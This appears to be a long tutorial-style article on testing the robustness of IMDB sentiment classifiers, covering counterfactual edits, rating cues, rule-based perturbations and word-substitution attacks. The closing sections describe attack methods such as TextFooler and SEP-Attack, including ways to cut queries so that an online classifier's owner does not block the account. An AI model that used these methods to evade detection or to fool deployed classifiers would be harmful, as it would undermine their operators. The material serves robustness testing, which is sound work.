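MiCE uses a second language model as an editor. Ross and colleagues used gradients to find the important words in each training review, hid them, and trained the editor to fill the gaps given the review's label. To edit a new review, the program hides some of its important words and gives the editor the opposite label. The editor proposes several ways to fill the gaps, and the classifier scores each one. The program varies the share of hidden words to find a small edit that changes the classifier's prediction. If no edit does, it keeps the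 most promising versions and edits them further until the prediction changes. MiCE changed the prediction for each of 5,000 test reviews, editing 17% to 19% of the words on average.

In one example, a reviewer praises a film's characters and acting, calls it fun, and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed the prediction to negative by replacing "7/10" with "4/10" and leaving all the praise in place. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues searched the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review for words that MiCE removed or inserted more often than their frequency would suggest. When an edit made the prediction negative, the most over-represented removals were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable", and the over-represented insertions included "1" and "4". When an edit made the prediction positive, MiCE tended to remove "4/10" and insert "10".

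The same lists contain "horrible", "excellent" and "awful". MiCE searches only for an edit that changes the prediction, so a person still has to separate the edits that reverse the review's verdict from those that reveal a shortcut. It also stops after finding one such edit. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, it changed only about 30% of the words they had changed. Its edits aren't strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough. Each edit took about 15 seconds.

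### How much in-text ratings matter

Before trying the attribution methods, Pezeshkpour and colleagues had measured the effect of the number directly, by changing it in their 100 test reviews.

| Change to the rating | Predictions that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Removed | 9% |
| Replaced by 10 minus the rating (1 becomes 9, 8 becomes 2) | 34% |
| Replaced by 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

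The model's confidence in its original predictions also fell. BERT kept its answer in most of these reviews when the number was removed, so the prose was evidently enough. But a number that contradicted the prose often outweighed it. The 34% and 38% measure influence rather than error, since a review that contradicts itself has no settled label. The two figures differ by only four reviews, so it isn't clear that extreme numbers have more effect.

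Ebert and colleagues found rating patterns in at least 12% of IMDB reviews, spread evenly over both labels and both halves of the dataset. If removing the number changes 9% of the predictions for those reviews, it changes about 1% of all predictions. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different BERT models and the search patterns will have missed some ratings. Still, reliance on typed ratings can't explain much of an accuracy of 93%. It matters more in a robustness test. If an editor reverses the prose and forgets the number, or changes both, the test may measure the classifier's response to the rating instead of the prose.

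### Testing a cue by changing it

The following procedure uses ratings, but it works for other cues with small changes.

1. Search the chosen originals for the cue and read every match. A search for ratings should cover "8 out of 10" and "eight stars" as well as "8/10", and it will also turn up "9/11" and "10 out of 10 for effort". Keep only numbers that give the reviewer's overall score.
2. Hide the number and have two readers judge the rest of the review. Keep it if both of them arrive at the gold label. Otherwise the number may be the only clear evidence of the verdict, and a classifier that depends on it is doing nothing wrong.
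3. Make one version without the number, one with a number on the same side (9 for 8), and one with a number on the other side (2 for 8). Change nothing else.
4. Make a control version by deleting something equally short that has no bearing on the verdict, such as the year of release. Some predictions change whatever the edit is. In a study of hate speech in tweets, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that hiding a random word changed 1.8% of them.
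5. Run the classifier on every version and record the probabilities as well as the labels. A drop from 0.99 to 0.55 shows dependence even though the label stays the same.
6. Compare each version with the control, separately for positive and negative originals.

For a genre word, step 3 becomes swapping it for another genre, and the readers have to check that the word doesn't affect the verdict. Joshi and colleagues cite a review that says a film was "on a similar level as Titanic". Film titles are normally irrelevant to sentiment, but replacing this one could reverse the meaning. Similarly, "too much romance for a horror film" is a complaint only because of its genre words.

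Removing or replacing a cue shows whether the prediction needs it, but not whether the cue is enough to produce the prediction whatever the rest of the review says. To test that, as Joshi and colleagues explain, the tester has to keep the cue and change the text around it. For the running example, which praises the cast and ends with "8/10", a suitable variant would be "My brother gave it 8/10, but the cast is dreadful and I would never watch it again." This variant keeps the rating but is clearly negative.

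The drawback is that such a variant also introduces another person's opinion, and a classifier may fail because of that rather than the number. Joshi and colleagues show how large this effect can be in natural language inference. They used two test sets to test whether RoBERTa relies on words shared between two sentences. On the examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa scored 94% on one set and 56% on the other, apparently because the second set also contained constructions that were rare in training.

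Editors can also leave gaps in the set of edited reviews. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) imagine product reviews of which 90% are sincere and 10% sarcastic. An editor who has to change the sentiment behind a cheerful review will assume that the writer was sincere and write an unhappy version. But if the writer was being sarcastic and hated the product, they would have sounded neutral had they liked it, and the editor never writes that neutral version. Mouli and colleagues prove that training on such edits need not make a classifier invariant, and a test built from the edits omits the same cases. They propose giving editors a list of the likely contexts. For ratings, the list should include the sarcastic "10/10".

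### The dispute over what is spurious

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the in-text rating an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from prose that doesn't already contain the answer. On IMDB, the rating nearly gives away the gold label, which is derived from the star rating the same user gave. It is also legitimate evidence of sentiment, and any human reader would use it. Whether a classifier is wrong to rely on it therefore depends on what "spurious" means.

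Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view. In what they call a competency problem, no single word, not even "amazing", should make either label more likely than the other. A word's effect depends on its context. Because a reviewer can write "not amazing" or "amazing that anyone paid for this", a competent reader would never judge a review by that word alone. If most reviews with "amazing" are positive, that is a fact about how people write film reviews, and a classifier can use it without understanding a sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that this is useful to someone who only wants reviews sorted, but they object to it in tests that are supposed to measure understanding. Their view also has the practical advantage that nobody has to list the legitimate words, so a tester can't miss a cue by assuming it is legitimate.

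They also explain why such associations don't go away with more data. Suppose the word and the label start out unrelated, but whenever a writer produces a positive review containing "zombie", the writer discards it with probability *r* and starts again. The share of reviews containing the word that are negative is then 1/(2 − *r*). An *r* of one third gives the 60% in the invented case. Collecting more reviews from the same writers leaves the share at 60% and only makes the association easier to detect.

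On this view, "8/10" is as much an artifact as "superb", and changing it to "2/10" is sensible because it separates the number from its usual label. But the edits have to be balanced. Gardner and colleagues advise that changes to any feature should reverse the label about half the time. So for every review in which "2/10" comes with a reversed verdict, the tester needs another with the same score and a verdict that is still favourable, such as "The papers gave it 2/10, but the cast is superb and I would watch it again." The IMDB contrast pairs published in 2020 lack this balance because every edit reverses the label. Gardner and colleagues found no visible difference between the word-label associations in the edited reviews and those in the originals.

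Eisenstein replies that this treats very different associations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" to mean bad. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. Moreover, the toy grammar makes every word uninformative only if negation is exactly as common as its absence under both labels, and a larger grammar would have to meet more such conditions. Nearly every word in a real collection will therefore predict the label to some extent, and the statistics can't identify the harmful ones. That requires knowledge of the task, for instance that the identity of the actors shouldn't affect the verdict. This seems right, but the z-statistic can still help find candidates, since Eisenstein agrees that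 a spurious cue must at least be associated with the label.

By this test, "8/10" belongs with "amazing". Changing it to "2/10" changes the sentiment expressed, so a classifier that moves towards "negative" is responding to evidence. Relying on ratings is still a concern. Eisenstein argues that the meanings of words stay much the same from one collection to another, while their frequencies change. A score of 2/10 is bad on any website, but reviewers on many sites don't type scores, and a classifier that relied on them would do badly there.

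Veitch and colleagues model a review's text as shaped by both the user's opinion of the film and the film's genre. The tester names a factor that shouldn't matter, such as genre, which is a judgement that depends on how the classifier will be used. Veitch and colleagues then use their theory to derive what follows from that choice. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise defines invariance tests by a property that the analyst believes to be causally irrelevant.

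You can check whether a classifier depends on genre without editing any reviews. Among reviews with the same star rating, a genre-invariant classifier's predictions shouldn't vary with genre. If a classifier gets 95% of positive romance reviews right but only 88% of positive horror reviews, and chance can't explain the gap, it isn't genre-invariant. A classifier can pass this check and still depend on genre, because opposite effects on individual reviews can cancel out.

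Genre invariance also matters for using a classifier on a new collection of reviews. Suppose the link between genre and rating differs in the new collection, while the causes of the text and the overall share of each label stay the same. Veitch and colleagues prove that, among genre-invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest error on the old reviews (measured by a standard training loss) also has the lowest error on the new ones.

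Genre-invariance does not apply to "8/10", because the user's opinion produces both the number and the praise. To rule out the influence of the user's habit of typing a score, the right comparison is the same review without the number. Changing the 8 to a 2 would take a different opinion, which would also have changed the prose. IMDB users would therefore hardly ever write the version with "2/10" and the original praise, so on the causal account a changed prediction is weak evidence of a spurious dependence.

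Joshi and colleagues offer a way to apply this to evidence that a reader would also use. Depending on such evidence is a fault only when the classifier ignores other evidence it needs. For ratings, the fault would be ignoring the prose, and the tester can check for this by deleting "8/10", without having to settle the dispute. When the rating is changed to "2/10" instead, the prediction is an error if it differs from the label most readers give the changed review, whether the classifier switched to "negative" or stayed with "positive". If readers are split, the tester can report how often the prediction followed the number, but shouldn't add those cases to the error rate.

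## Making label-preserving edits by rule

A tester can check a suspected cue by changing only that feature of a review. But a classifier can also react to changes that a tester wouldn't suspect from word counts, such as a misspelling or a contraction. A program can make such edits in every original review by following a fixed rule. If the rule hasn't accidentally changed the review's verdict, the gold label still applies, and a changed prediction is a failure of invariance.

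### The three test types in CheckList

Many of these edits appear in CheckList, the testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues. They arrange their tests in a grid, with a row for each ability (such as vocabulary, negation or robustness to typos) and a column for each of three test types.

- In a minimum functionality test, the tester writes simple texts with known labels to check a single ability. A template with slots for a negation, a verb and an object produces "I didn't love the food" and many sentences like it.
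- In an invariance test, the tester makes a label-preserving edit to an existing text.
- In a directional expectation test, such as the one that added "You are lame." to tweets, the tester checks only that the prediction doesn't move the wrong way.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with two labels. The invariance tests used tweets addressed to airlines, with these failure rates:

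| Edit to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Exchange one neutral word for another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

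BERT and RoBERTa had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on ordinary SST-2 sentences, so good accuracy didn't prevent these failures. The failure rates are a poor guide to IMDB, though, because the models are old, tweets are shorter than reviews, and the tests allowed a third label, "neutral", which gives a prediction more ways to change.

The minimum functionality tests produced much higher failure rates. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services failed at least 90% of the time and BERT failed 84.8%, but RoBERTa failed only 7.2%. When a sentence contrasted the author's opinion with other people's, failure rates ranged from 30.0% for RoBERTa to 68.0% for Amazon. Confusing other people's opinions with the author's could also explain failures on the rating test that begins "My brother gave it 8/10".

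### Six edits and how they can change the label

**Typos** test whether the classifier depends on exact spelling. People read "supreb" as "superb", but a tokenizer may split it into fragments that rarely appear together in the model's training data. The usual rules swap two neighbouring letters, or delete, insert or replace one. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service whose catalogue of 68 edits separates random typos from realistic ones, such as hitting a neighbouring key or spelling a word phonetically. Two studies of "typos" may therefore have tested quite different edits.

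A typo can also produce another real word. One wrong letter turns "a sappy ending" into "a happy ending", and "I would not watch it again" into "I would now watch it again". Rejecting every typo that yields a dictionary word prevents both.

Changing **contractions** tests whether the classifier treats "do not" and "don't" alike. A program can do this with only a list of matching forms, and the meaning rarely changes. Expanding is riskier than contracting, because "he'd" can mean "he had" or "he would", and a program may also rewrite the title of *Don't Look Now*. Dropping the apostrophe is a typo, and it can turn "we'll" into "well" or "I'll" into "ill". A review with no phrase to change will pass automatically, so the tester should leave it out of the count.

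**Synonym swaps** test whether the prediction depends on a particular word. The program can take replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, or choose words with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) point out in *The King is Naked* that "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so a swap chosen this way can reverse the sentiment. WordNet may offer a synonym for the wrong sense, like "throw" for "cast". Ribeiro and colleagues combine it with a language model, keeping only the synonyms that the model also suggests in that position. Even a correct synonym can be weaker than the original, and replacing "superb" with "fine" in a mixed review might change the correct label.

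**Name swaps** show whether the classifier links a person or place with praise or blame. A name recogniser finds the names, and the program replaces each with one from a list, using the same replacement throughout the review. Names in film reviews often express opinions, so swapping them can change the sentiment. "Worthy of Hitchcock" is praise, but "worthy of Ed Wood" is an insult because Wood is famous for directing bad films. Place names can also express opinions, as in "pure Hollywood". It is safer to swap only names that identify a character or cast member, and to skip any name in a comparison. Invented replacements avoid bringing in another actor's reputation.

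**Paraphrases** change the wording and sentence structure together. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that word swaps are no substitute for them. A classifier may handle both "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" but fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which no word-by-word replacement would produce. Simple rules can turn active sentences into passive ones, but freer paraphrases need a language model or a person, and either may tone down a harsh verdict, explain a joke or leave out the "8/10". "Despite a thin plot, the film is watchable thanks to its cast" is a natural paraphrase of the running example, but it loses most of the enthusiasm.

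Adding **irrelevant sentences** tests whether they change the classifier's prediction. The tester writes a list of neutral sentences, such as "I saw it on a Tuesday", and the program inserts one at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. A sentence like "The cinema was almost empty" is risky because a reader may take it as a sign that the film is bad. Plot summary is also risky, because a sentence about a murder contains negative words without expressing an opinion of the film. Plot sentences make a harder and useful test, but the tester should score them separately from sentences like the one about Tuesday.

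### How much of the review to change

The most important choice is the dose, the share of the review that the program edits. One typo affects about 5% of the words in the 21-word running example but only 0.4% of those in a 230-word review, which needs about 12 typos to reach the same dose. A single typo in a long review is therefore a very easy test for a classifier.

The effect of dose is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that five of the 230 words carry the verdict and the program edits *k* different words at random. The chance that it hits at least one of the five is

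*P = 1 − C(225, k) / C(230, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*.

| Share of words edited | Words edited | Chance of hitting at least one of the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 1 | 2% |
| 1% | 2 | 4% |
| 5% | 12 | 24% |
| 10% | 23 | 41% |
| 20% | 46 | 68% |

One typo leaves all five words that reveal the verdict intact in 98% of the edited reviews. A typo in one of those words may not change the classifier's prediction, because the other four still indicate the right label. A short text often has only one such word, so the same amount of editing can affect the prediction more than it would for a long review.

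Experiments on short sentences show that the effect of a typo depends heavily on which word it changes. *Adv-BERT*, a 2020 study of misspellings, used a trained BERT model's gradients to find the words that most influenced each prediction in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It found that one typo in the most influential word cut accuracy by 22.6%, while ten typos in the least influential words cut it by only 9%. A random-typo test should choose words at random, because targeting influential words is a step towards searching for the worst edit and no longer measures robustness to ordinary typing mistakes.

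Some evidence suggests that perturbations reduce a classifier's accuracy less on long reviews. *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) compares IMDB with Amazon product reviews and Yelp business reviews, using attacks on 1% to 15% of the words. Attacks on 5% or more of the words did the least damage on IMDB, where they reduced accuracy by about 44%, compared with as much as 85% on Yelp. IMDB reviews are typically longer, but they also differ in subject, and the classifier started with 97% accuracy on IMDB and only 92% on Yelp, so length may not be the whole explanation. The attacks also targeted particular words, so these results are weak evidence of how random typos would affect accuracy.

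*Noisy Text Data* (2020) provides a suitable design for IMDB. It makes several copies of the dataset, each with a different percentage of random spelling noise in every review, and compares BERT's performance on each copy with that on the clean reviews. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) does much the same with SST-2 sentences, at typo rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and gives every model the same edited sentences. It also records how much the typos lengthen the input, since a misspelled word often takes more tokens. On IMDB, a high typo rate can therefore push the end of a review past the classifier's length limit.

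Rewrites don't have a fixed number of edited words, so their strength needs a different scale. *Fuzzy Reasoning Chain (FRC)* (2025) uses GPT-4o to make three versions of each text. The mildest replaces one or two words with synonyms, the next also restructures the sentence, and the strongest rewrites it completely. Stability is 1 minus the average change in the probability of a sentiment label. For Qwen2.5-32b, prompted to reason step by step, stability fell from 0.91 to 0.81 to 0.68 as the rewrites got stronger. The texts were tweets and Chinese takeaway reviews. People only spot-checked the rewrites, so some of the fall may come from rewrites that changed the sentiment, which is more likely in a complete rewrite than in a synonym swap.

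### Plotting the failure rate

It is better to apply each kind of edit at several doses and plot a curve, because the single number from one dose is hard to interpret.

1. Choose doses in advance, for example 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of words. Include a single-word edit for comparison with studies that used one.
2. Put the eligible words of each review in random order. Edit the first 1%, then continue down the list to 5%, and so on. Each heavier version then contains all the edits of the lighter ones, so the curve doesn't jump merely because the program picked different words.
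3. Give every classifier the same edited texts.
4. Put the share of words actually edited on the horizontal axis and the share of changed predictions on the vertical axis, with a separate curve for each kind of edit.

For added sentences, the horizontal axis should show the number of added words relative to the original length. For paraphrases, it can show the share of the original words that the editor replaced or removed.

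Accuracy alone can hide much of an edit's effect. Tran describes early results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with an edit that swaps commonly confused words such as "their" and "there". About 50 of each model's answers changed, but accuracy barely moved because the edit corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Counting changed predictions reveals the effect, and the tester can then count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately.

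The shape of the curve is also informative. If typos change 1% of a classifier's predictions at a dose of 5% and 3% at a dose of 20%, the classifier is probably robust to ordinary typing mistakes. If another classifier changes 8% of its predictions at the lowest dose and the curve then stays flat, some reviews are probably so close to its decision boundary that almost any edit changes their predicted label.

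### Random seeds and control edits

A random edit depends on a seed, the number that determines which words the program picks. With one seed, a classifier may look robust because the typos missed the important words. Using five seeds gives five edited versions of each review at each dose, so the tester can report the average, lowest and highest failure rates. If the classifier fails on a review under only one of the five seeds, it is probably sensitive to a particular word in that review, while if it fails under all five, its prediction is fragile wherever the typos fall.

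Counting every review that fails at least once is a mistake because it amounts to a crude search for the worst edit. If each edited version of a review had an independent 4% chance of failing, 18% of the reviews would fail at least once in five versions, and more seeds would raise that figure.

The tester also needs a control edit that leaves the text unchanged, such as the one called "baseline" in Tran's catalogue. A fine-tuned classifier with fixed settings should make the same prediction each time it receives the same text, so any change points to a fault in the tester's code. A hosted language model may make different predictions for the same text, and the control measures how often this happens. If 4% of predictions change with typos and 1.5% change with the control, only about 2.5 percentage points are plausibly due to the typos.

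A second control can make a trivial change, such as doubling a space, to check whether the classifier reacts to any alteration at all. Even a trivial change can still have an effect, and Tran lists cases in which a doubled space turned a correct answer into a wrong one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that classify short messages, found milder effects. Dropping punctuation and swapping neighbouring words changed almost nothing for any model, while typos, alone or mixed with other noise, lowered one model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average.

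These precautions matter more when samples are small. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) reports that typos cut ChatGPT's accuracy on Stanford Sentiment Treebank sentences from 80.65% to 61.29%. Those percentages match 25 and 19 correct answers out of 31, so the sample may have been as small as 31 sentences.

### Letting a language model make the edits

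A language model can make edits that are difficult to write as rules, such as a change of style. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o an instruction and examples for each of 17 kinds of edit, and discarded results that changed more of the text than expected. Crowd workers then rejected edits that were incorrect or didn't read fluently. Other workers labelled the edited texts without knowing the original labels, and *FLUKE* dropped any text they judged neutral.

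For most kinds of edit, 70% to 90% of the texts passed the first check, which covered four classification tasks. The pass rate was 93% for changes of style and 75% for changes to words' meanings, including synonyms. It was only 50% when GPT-4o had to replace a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix. So even a capable model made many mistakes, and how many it made depended heavily on the instruction.

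The sentiment test used about 100 edited SST-2 sentences for each kind of edit and included eight models, among them BERT, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The score is the percentage of sentences for which a model's prediction went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When there are two labels and the edit preserves the label, this equals the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Edit | Average of eight models | Lowest to highest |
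| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuation | 1.5% | 0% to 3% |
| Spelling | 2.1% | 0% to 6% |
| Synonyms and related word changes | 4.1% | 1% to 6% |
| Casual style | 5.5% | 2% to 9% |
| Names and cultural references | 6.0% | 3% to 9% |
| Active to passive | 6.8% | 3% to 10% |
| Added opinion word | 14.1% | 10% to 19% |
| Negation | 19.1% | 15.6% to 25% |

Fluent changes caused more failures than spelling mistakes, so a test limited to typos could miss most failures. The size of the edits may explain some of the difference, since a spelling edit alters one or two letters while a change of style can affect the whole sentence. The differences between individual models are mostly too small to trust. GPT-5 had no failures on 100 sentences with spelling edits, but its true failure rate could still be about 3%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran at a setting that allows their answers to vary randomly, and the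 study doesn't report a control with unchanged text.

GPT-4o made the edits and was also one of the models tested, which might have given it an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well it made a kind of edit and how well it performed the tasks on text edited that way.

Their human labels also show why a rule for negation is unreliable. After GPT-4o added a negation, workers gave a new label to only 53% of the sentences and kept the old label for the rest. A tester therefore can't assume that a negation will preserve the label, or that it will reverse it.

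Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, did make that assumption. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, checks how a program's output changes when its input changes, without needing the correct output for each input. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by applying four simple rules to about 200 short reviews. Predictions stayed the same for 100% of the synonym edits, 98.5% of the typos and 96.5% of the changes in word order. Negation changed the prediction in only 28.5% of cases, which they interpret as a serious weakness in the model.

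The edits make this hard to accept. One rule-made negation reads "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which expresses no clear sentiment. If only about half of the negated sentences actually changed their label, as in the FLUKE data, a perfect classifier would score about 50% on this test. The perfect synonym score is also doubtful, because the program used a fixed list of replacements, and any sentence without a listed word would have stayed unchanged and passed.

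The typo result amounts to three failures in 200 sentences. Karanam and Bhargav print two of them, and in both DistilBERT changed its prediction from "positive" to "negative" after the typo. One sentence says that a film's ambitions "far exceed the abilities" of its makers, and the other mentions a "disjointed, haphazard script". Both sentences are unfavourable, so the typo seems to have corrected the prediction each time. Both cases are still failures of invariance, but they don't show that typos made the classifier less accurate.

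### Having readers check a sample

Before running any classifier, the tester should have people label a random sample of the edited reviews. Tran used a language model to check whether edits preserved meaning. The model rated 74% of the word-level edits, which include typos, contractions and synonyms, as having the same meaning as the original. However, that figure comes from only six input texts, and a judgement about meaning doesn't determine which sentiment label a film review should have.

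One workable way to check the edits is to mix 100 unedited reviews with 100 reviews for each kind of edit, all at the heaviest level of editing. Two readers separately mark each text as positive, negative, mixed or impossible to tell. They must not have seen the original versions of the edited reviews or their labels, so neither reader should get two versions of the same review. An edit counts as valid only if both readers choose the label that the test assigns to the edited review.

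The unedited reviews provide a baseline for how often readers disagree with the label. If readers confirm the labels of 97% of the originals and 96% of the reviews with typos, the typos have done little to obscure the verdicts. If they confirm only 82% of the reviews with synonym swaps, the rule is probably changing verdicts or making them unclear, and a classifier's failures on those reviews are very weak evidence that it lacks robustness.

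The tester sets the pass mark beforehand, for instance 95% agreement, and drops every kind of edit that falls below it. The pass mark has to be strict because classifiers' failure rates are often only a few per cent, and a similar share of faulty edits could account for all of the failures. If a kind of edit falls below the pass mark only at the heaviest dose, the tester can check a fresh sample at the next lower dose and end the curve at the highest dose that passes. An improved rule also needs a fresh sample, because the tester fitted it to the mistakes in the old one.

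## Searching for the worst word substitution

Random edits show how often ordinary changes to a review affect a classifier, but they can miss a weakness that appears only with a particular combination of words. To look for these weaknesses, a program can try many edits of the same review, using the classifier's output to choose the next one, until the prediction changes or it runs out of options. An edit found this way that changes the prediction is called an adversarial perturbation. Most of these programs replace words with near-synonyms, which keeps the sentence structure intact and limits the number of edits to try.

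### The parts of an attack

Researchers call such a program an attack, even when its user only wants to test their own classifier. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, break attacks down into common parts. The goal is a yes-or-no test of the classifier's output. For sentiment, the attack usually meets its goal when a correct prediction becomes wrong. The constraints are yes-or-no tests that compare the edited text with the original, and they come in four kinds:

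- the meaning stays the same;
- the edit adds no grammatical errors;
- the two texts share most of their characters;
- a reader wouldn't suspect that anyone had altered the text.

An edit succeeds only if it meets the attack's goal and all of its constraints. The attack also needs a source of replacement words, a search method and, often, a ranking of the words by their influence on the prediction.

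TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known example. The following steps apply it to the running example, "The plot is thin and the horror scenes drag, but the cast is superb and I would watch it again. 8/10." The probabilities in these steps are invented.

1. **Check the original.** The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.94, which is correct, so the attack can begin.
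2. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Without "superb" it falls to 0.70, so the importance of "superb" is 0.24. Without "drag" it rises to 0.96, so "drag" ranks near the bottom. TextFooler leaves common function words such as "the" alone.
3. **List replacements for the top word.** The candidates are the 50 nearest words in a set of counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each candidate must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word (1 means that two vectors point the same way) and be the same part of speech.
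4. **Check the whole text.** A second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and the edited text into vectors. TextFooler rejects the candidate if their cosine similarity is below 0.878.
5. **Query the classifier.** If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability most and goes on to the next word in the ranking.

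Suppose "magnificent" leaves the positive probability at 0.93 but "wondrous" lowers it to 0.66. TextFooler keeps "wondrous" and then replaces "watch" with "observe", which lowers the probability to 0.45 and makes the prediction negative. "The cast is wondrous and I would observe it again" is oddly worded but still favourable, so this is a real failure of invariance.

This search is greedy. It takes the best option at each step and doesn't go back, so it can miss two replacements that change the prediction only when made together. Alzantot and colleagues' 2018 genetic attack avoids this by keeping a population of edited reviews. It favours those that bring the classifier closest to an error, combines them and edits them further. It chooses each word's replacement from the eight nearest neighbours in a space of counter-fitted word vectors, and uses a language model to filter out those that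 make the text much less probable.

The genetic attack can also replace a word it has already replaced. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attack looks up the neighbours of the current word rather than the original one. "Superb" can therefore become "good" and then "decent", because each step is small enough to be allowed.

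Other attacks get their replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. BERT-Attack considers 48 suggestions for each word and BAE considers 50. The suggestions usually fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning, since "terrible" fits "the cast is ___" as well as "superb" does. The attacks therefore depend heavily on constraints to rule out such replacements. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists very different settings for the two attacks. BERT-Attack requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2 and may replace up to 40% of the words, while BAE requires a similarity of 0.936.

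A higher success rate doesn't prove that an attack has a better search method, because attacks also differ in which replacements they allow. Jin and colleagues reported a higher rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, but TextFooler allowed replacements with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack's threshold was 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often.

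### Success rates on IMDB

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified reviews for which the attack changes the prediction. Some studies instead report accuracy under attack, the share of all reviews that the classifier still gets right. If a classifier is right on 90% of reviews and the attack succeeds on two thirds of those, its accuracy under attack is 30%.

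Ordinary classifiers have done very badly on this measure. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each review in both directions, scored 89.1% on unedited IMDB reviews and 1.6% under the genetic attack. BERT fell from 92.1% to 10.3% under TextFooler. In a 2021 test on RoBERTa, a faster version of the genetic attack succeeded on only 38.2% of reviews. Because both the attack and the classifier were different, the gap between the results doesn't measure how much more robust RoBERTa is than the LSTM.

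More recent work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries, since the owner of an online classifier may block an account that sends thousands of near-identical reviews. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) prepared a dictionary of effective substitutions in advance. They attacked reviews containing the 200 most frequent suitable words in the IMDB data and recorded which replacements changed predictions. A replacement scores higher the more it affects the classifier's confidence and the more often it works, and lower the more it changes the meaning. One entry replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", which can make a positive prediction negative. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the prediction changes, then restores any word that didn't need replacing.

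They compared this attack with earlier ones on 1,000 IMDB reviews and a BERT classifier.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 55.31% | 3.01% | 805 |
| PWWS (synonyms from WordNet) | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 107 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.58% | 4.23% | 787 |
| SememePSO | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,624 |
| Enhos and colleagues | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27 |

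SememePSO takes its replacements from a database of basic units of meaning and searches many combinations at once, which is why it needs so many queries. The new attack's 27 queries don't include those used to build the dictionary. It is unclear why TextFooler needed only 107 queries, since the ranking alone takes one query per word and IMDB reviews often have more than 200 words. The BERT classifier was trained on only 1,000 reviews, so it may have been easier to attack than one trained on all 25,000.

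*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses even fewer queries by searching on substitute models. To attack BERT, it looks for edits that lower the combined confidence of four other classifiers, including RoBERTa and an LSTM. It first replaces more words than its limit allows, then undoes the least useful replacements. It repeats this ten times for each of four weightings of the substitute models, which gives 40 edited reviews. It then picks the ten most likely to work on a new classifier by checking whether slightly different versions of each review also lower the substitute models' confidence. The attack counts as a success if any of the ten changes BERT's prediction.

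On 500 IMDB reviews, this attack succeeded for 99.1% of the originals with BERT, 99.5% with an LSTM and 98.8% with TextCNN, a small convolutional network. TextFooler succeeded for only 7.1% with the same BERT classifier because Liu and colleagues limited it to 100 queries, which is often too few even to rank the words of a review. The comparison shows how efficiently each attack uses queries, and doesn't show that BERT withstands TextFooler.

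SEP-Attack also succeeded on 85.4% of IMDB reviews against a BERT model trained on adversarial examples, and on 97.9% against one with a separate defence. Liu and colleagues tested it against larger language models on Yelp business reviews instead of IMDB. It succeeded on 65.0% of these reviews with Llama 3 8B, 72.9% with Mistral 7B and 64.4% with GPT-3.5. All three models are old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

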